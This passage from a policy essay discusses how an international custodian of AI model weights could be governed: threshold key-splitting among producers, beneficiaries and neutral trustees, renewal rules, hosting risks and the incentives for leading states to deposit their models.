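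That is easier to accept for a hosted model than for a transfer of weights, which nobody can undo. The custodian could keep the 30-day limit for hosted access but hand over weights only after the panel had cleared them. This would give the panel a veto over transfers, though the applicant could use the hosted model while it waited.

Some governments may not accept the panel. Finke discusses a council of experts that would decide when AI development could safely resume, and he expects states to disagree with it. The experts might worry more than a government about rogue AI and less about unemployment, or they might be more cautious overall. Governments would see the council's power as a limit on their sovereignty. He suggests asking the experts narrower questions that the states have agreed are important.

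The custodian's panel could decide whether a model, with its safeguards on, gives useful help with the attacks listed in the criteria or with equally serious ones. It should not judge how the applicant treats its neighbours. P1 would probably try to raise that question anyway, by arguing that a model is dangerous only when certain parties hold it.

### Splitting the key

The custodian could also encrypt the weights and divide the decryption key among several holders. This would act as a second voting rule alongside the board's.

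The standard method is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is the number 5. Draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as y = 5 + 3x, and give three people one point each: (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 5, but one person alone cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

To require eight people, the custodian would use a curve with more bends:

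y = k + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₇x⁷

Here k is the key and the other coefficients are random. Eight points determine the curve, and therefore the key. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number, so that seven points reveal nothing about k. In general, according to *TeeDAO* (2026), any t + 1 shares can reconstruct the secret, while t or fewer reveal nothing; here t is 7.

Suppose the custodian issues 15 shares: five to producers, five to beneficiaries and five to neutral trustees. Any eight shares are enough to decrypt a model. Preventing decryption also takes eight, because withholding eight leaves only seven. No group can decrypt a model or prevent its decryption alone, but any two groups together can do either.

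Suppose P1, P2 and three secondary producers hold the producers' shares. In the dispute over the release, P2 and the beneficiaries have six shares and need the support of two trustees to approve it. P1 and the three secondary producers have four shares, so they need four trustees to block it, or three if P2 joins them.

The board and the key holders could disagree. Release by default takes away the producers' veto, but if all five producers and three trustees left their shares in the safe, the applicant would get nothing. Eight holders could also decrypt a model the board had refused to release. Even if the treaty required the holders to carry out the board's decisions, they could still fail to turn up.

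The AGI project Forethought describes would give parts of the encrypted weights only to its nine founders, so other states would have no say over decryption.

### Who could be a neutral trustee?

The internet already uses something like neutral trustees. IANA, which manages the top level of the internet's naming system, has a signing key that lets computers check that an address is genuine. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate the key. The officers must come from separate organisations, and none may be affiliated with the three that run the system.

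IANA has 14 of these officers, seven for each of two sites, and another seven people hold shares that can recover a backup. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists officers from Chile, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, among other countries. One of the recovery holders is from China and two are from the United States. These representatives are unpaid volunteers who have passed background checks, and IANA can dismiss an officer who attends no ceremonies in a year, according to its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*.

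This arrangement has lasted since 2010 with holders from rival countries, which is encouraging. But hardly anybody gains if a signing ceremony fails, whereas P1 might gain a good deal if a custodian's trustee refused to act, and the trustee's own government could order the refusal. The custodian could allow only one trustee per country and take none from producer states, but the remaining countries may also depend on P1.

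IANA's staff choose the holders. At a custodian, this would let the head's office pick the people with the deciding shares. Both groups should probably have to approve each trustee, with a draw from a list of qualified people if the groups cannot agree.

Trustees can also lose their keys. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) describes a 2025 online election held by the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of cryptographers. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the result. One trustee lost his part, so nobody could read the result. The society decided to hold the election again, this time requiring only two of the three parts.

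The custodian could lose seven of its 15 shares and still decrypt a model, but the balance between the groups would change. If all five trustees lost their shares, a release would still need eight of the remaining ten, so any three producers or any three beneficiaries could block it.

In the basic scheme a stolen share never expires, as *TeeDAO* points out, so a thief could collect eight of them over ten years. Newer schemes replace the shares at intervals and can change the holders without changing the secret. The thief would then have to get eight shares before the next replacement.

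### Keeping control after decryption

In the threshold systems that *Thetacrypt* (2025) describes, enough key holders can jointly decrypt a file without putting the key together in one place. NIST, the American standards agency, is drawing up standards for such systems. But once the weights are decrypted, the machine that runs the model has a readable copy that the key holders no longer control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which discusses an international body that issues decryption keys, therefore treats locked weights as a way to delay or control deployment, not as a complete safeguard.

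*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to keep more control. Developers could encrypt a model so that only particular chips can decrypt it, though someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key unless the makers had hardened the chip. Or a monitored data centre could run a small but essential part of the model, such as one layer, while other machines ran the rest.

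With the second method, a beneficiary state could run most of a model at home, and the custodian would need far fewer machines. The custodian would stop computing its own layer to suspend the state. The state would need a working connection to the custodian for every answer.

The custodian could also require the holders to renew access periodically. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine AI chips that would obey only rules signed by a group of states. In their basic design, a new set of rules needs every state's signature and expires after perhaps three months. A smaller number of states, such as a majority, can extend the old rules, so one state cannot shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

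A custodian could likewise require eight shares for a first release but only five, under a separate key, for each renewal. Five beneficiaries could then keep a running model going alone. Ending access would take 11 refusals, which means all the producers' and trustees' shares and one of the beneficiaries'. If each renewal also required eight shares, eight refusals would end access, and P1 would only have to persuade holders not to act.

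Aarne and Petrie warn that low thresholds for renewal could let a few states secretly extend old rules and keep using them after everyone had agreed to stricter ones. At a custodian, five holders could keep serving a state that both groups had voted to suspend, so every renewal should go into a log that all the members can read.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips could always allow certain uses that the authorities had approved, such as running a model that had passed its safety checks. A suspended state could then still run an older model without needing anyone's consent. They think early versions of the hardware could not do this reliably.

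### Would the producers deposit their models?

P1 would want more than one of the 15 shares. Aarne and Petrie expect any major state to demand enough votes to block new rules by itself, because it would fear that the others might combine against it or force it to share its technology. P1 would need eight shares to block rules alone, which would also let it decrypt any model alone. Aarne and Petrie think states might accept a rule without individual vetoes if they were unsure which of them would end up isolated. P1 has no such doubts while it leads, though P2 and the secondary producers may.

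Even if P2 supports the beneficiaries' releases, it might prefer a voting rule that leaves them dependent on its goodwill. With weighted votes or a producer majority, P2 can decide whether a suspension passes. With equal votes, its vote never matters as long as the beneficiaries vote together. It never matters under the double majority either, because P1's group already has seven of the eight producers.

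P1 would give up the most under release by default, since after depositing a model it could not choose who used it. It could still choose whether to deposit a new model, unless the treaty made deposits compulsory. This answers more of the safety objection, because P1 could keep a model at home if it thought the model too dangerous for anybody abroad. It could not deposit a model for its friends and then deny it to one enemy. The weakness is that P1 could call every new model too dangerous.

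P1's companies might still want to take part. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) attributes to Dennis and colleagues the suggestion that sharing the benefits of AI may appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. A custodian could help P1's companies with customers who fear being cut off. President Macron warned that buyers of American AI would have this fear. The custodian could also pay the companies for each use.

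Competition from P2 is probably a stronger reason. Finke assumes that American models will stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If P1 led P2 by the same margin and refused to deposit anything, P2 could supply the custodian alone, with models seven months behind the best. Those would be good enough for most hospitals and tax offices. P1 would then see 24 countries build their public services on its rival's technology, and it might decide that depositing was the smaller loss.

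This pressure works only if P2 wants a custodian. Both producers might prefer to sell access directly and keep the power to withdraw it. And beneficiaries that relied only on P2's deposits would still depend on one foreign government for every new model.

Producers would also want to be able to withdraw. Finke argues that a state is more likely to break a treaty that leaves it too little sovereignty. He recommends that a treaty limiting AI training let states withdraw on four months' notice, because the fastest builders have put up a frontier data centre in about that time. About 72% of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites had longer notice periods.

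A custodian's users would need more than four months to rebuild a hospital's records around another model. The treaty could let a producer stop making deposits after a year's notice while the custodian kept everything it already had. Leaving out a withdrawal clause would not help much, because a producer that wanted to leave could stop sending files, even though the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, generally bars withdrawal from a treaty that has no such clause.

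The founders could reduce the burden on producers by asking for each model six or twelve months after its commercial release. By then, the producer would have earned most of its early profits and had time to find faults. The beneficiaries would always be using older models, but they might get more of them.

### What no vote controls

The custodian's machines have to be in some country and would be subject to its laws. Suppose a secondary producer hosts them. The members approve the release by 25 votes to 7, and the host then bans the export of AI services to the applicant. The vote is valid, but the applicant still has no model. A host agreement could give the custodian immunity from such bans, as the BIS has immunity from seizure, but the host would still control the power supply.

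A war could have the same effect. In June 2026, attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf on the grounds that the centres supported one side's military operations. According to Stauffacher, the damage interrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. A custodian with three sites, each able to carry half the work, could lose one and still do all its work. It would pay for 50% more computing than it needed on an ordinary day.

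The board cannot control other copies of the weights either. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need to break the protections on only one chip to take a powerful model out of a controlled system. Whoever has the stolen copy can ignore a suspension. The producers also keep their originals, so P2 could still serve a state that the custodian had suspended, and P1 could still refuse one that the custodian had approved.

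A release does not create computing power either. Suppose the custodian's machines can answer 100 million requests a day and each of the 24 beneficiaries wants 10 million, or 240 million in all. An equal division would give each beneficiary about 42% of what it asked for. Somebody has to decide whose requests wait, and a state that wins every vote on access could still have most of its requests delayed.

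Buying machines for the beneficiaries would only partly solve this. Stauffacher points out that donated hardware is useless without electricity, connections and engineers, and that about a third of humanity is still offline. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises the possibility of the United States keeping many AI chips in a place it had little control over and using them remotely. If P1 did this in a few beneficiary states, it would have something to lose by cutting them off, though it could still refuse to send spare parts.

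The board cannot stop weights from going out of date. If P1 released a new model every four months and stopped making deposits, the custodian would be three models behind after a year. A two-year-old model could probably still translate documents and check tax returns, but it might be a poor defence against hackers who had the newest one.
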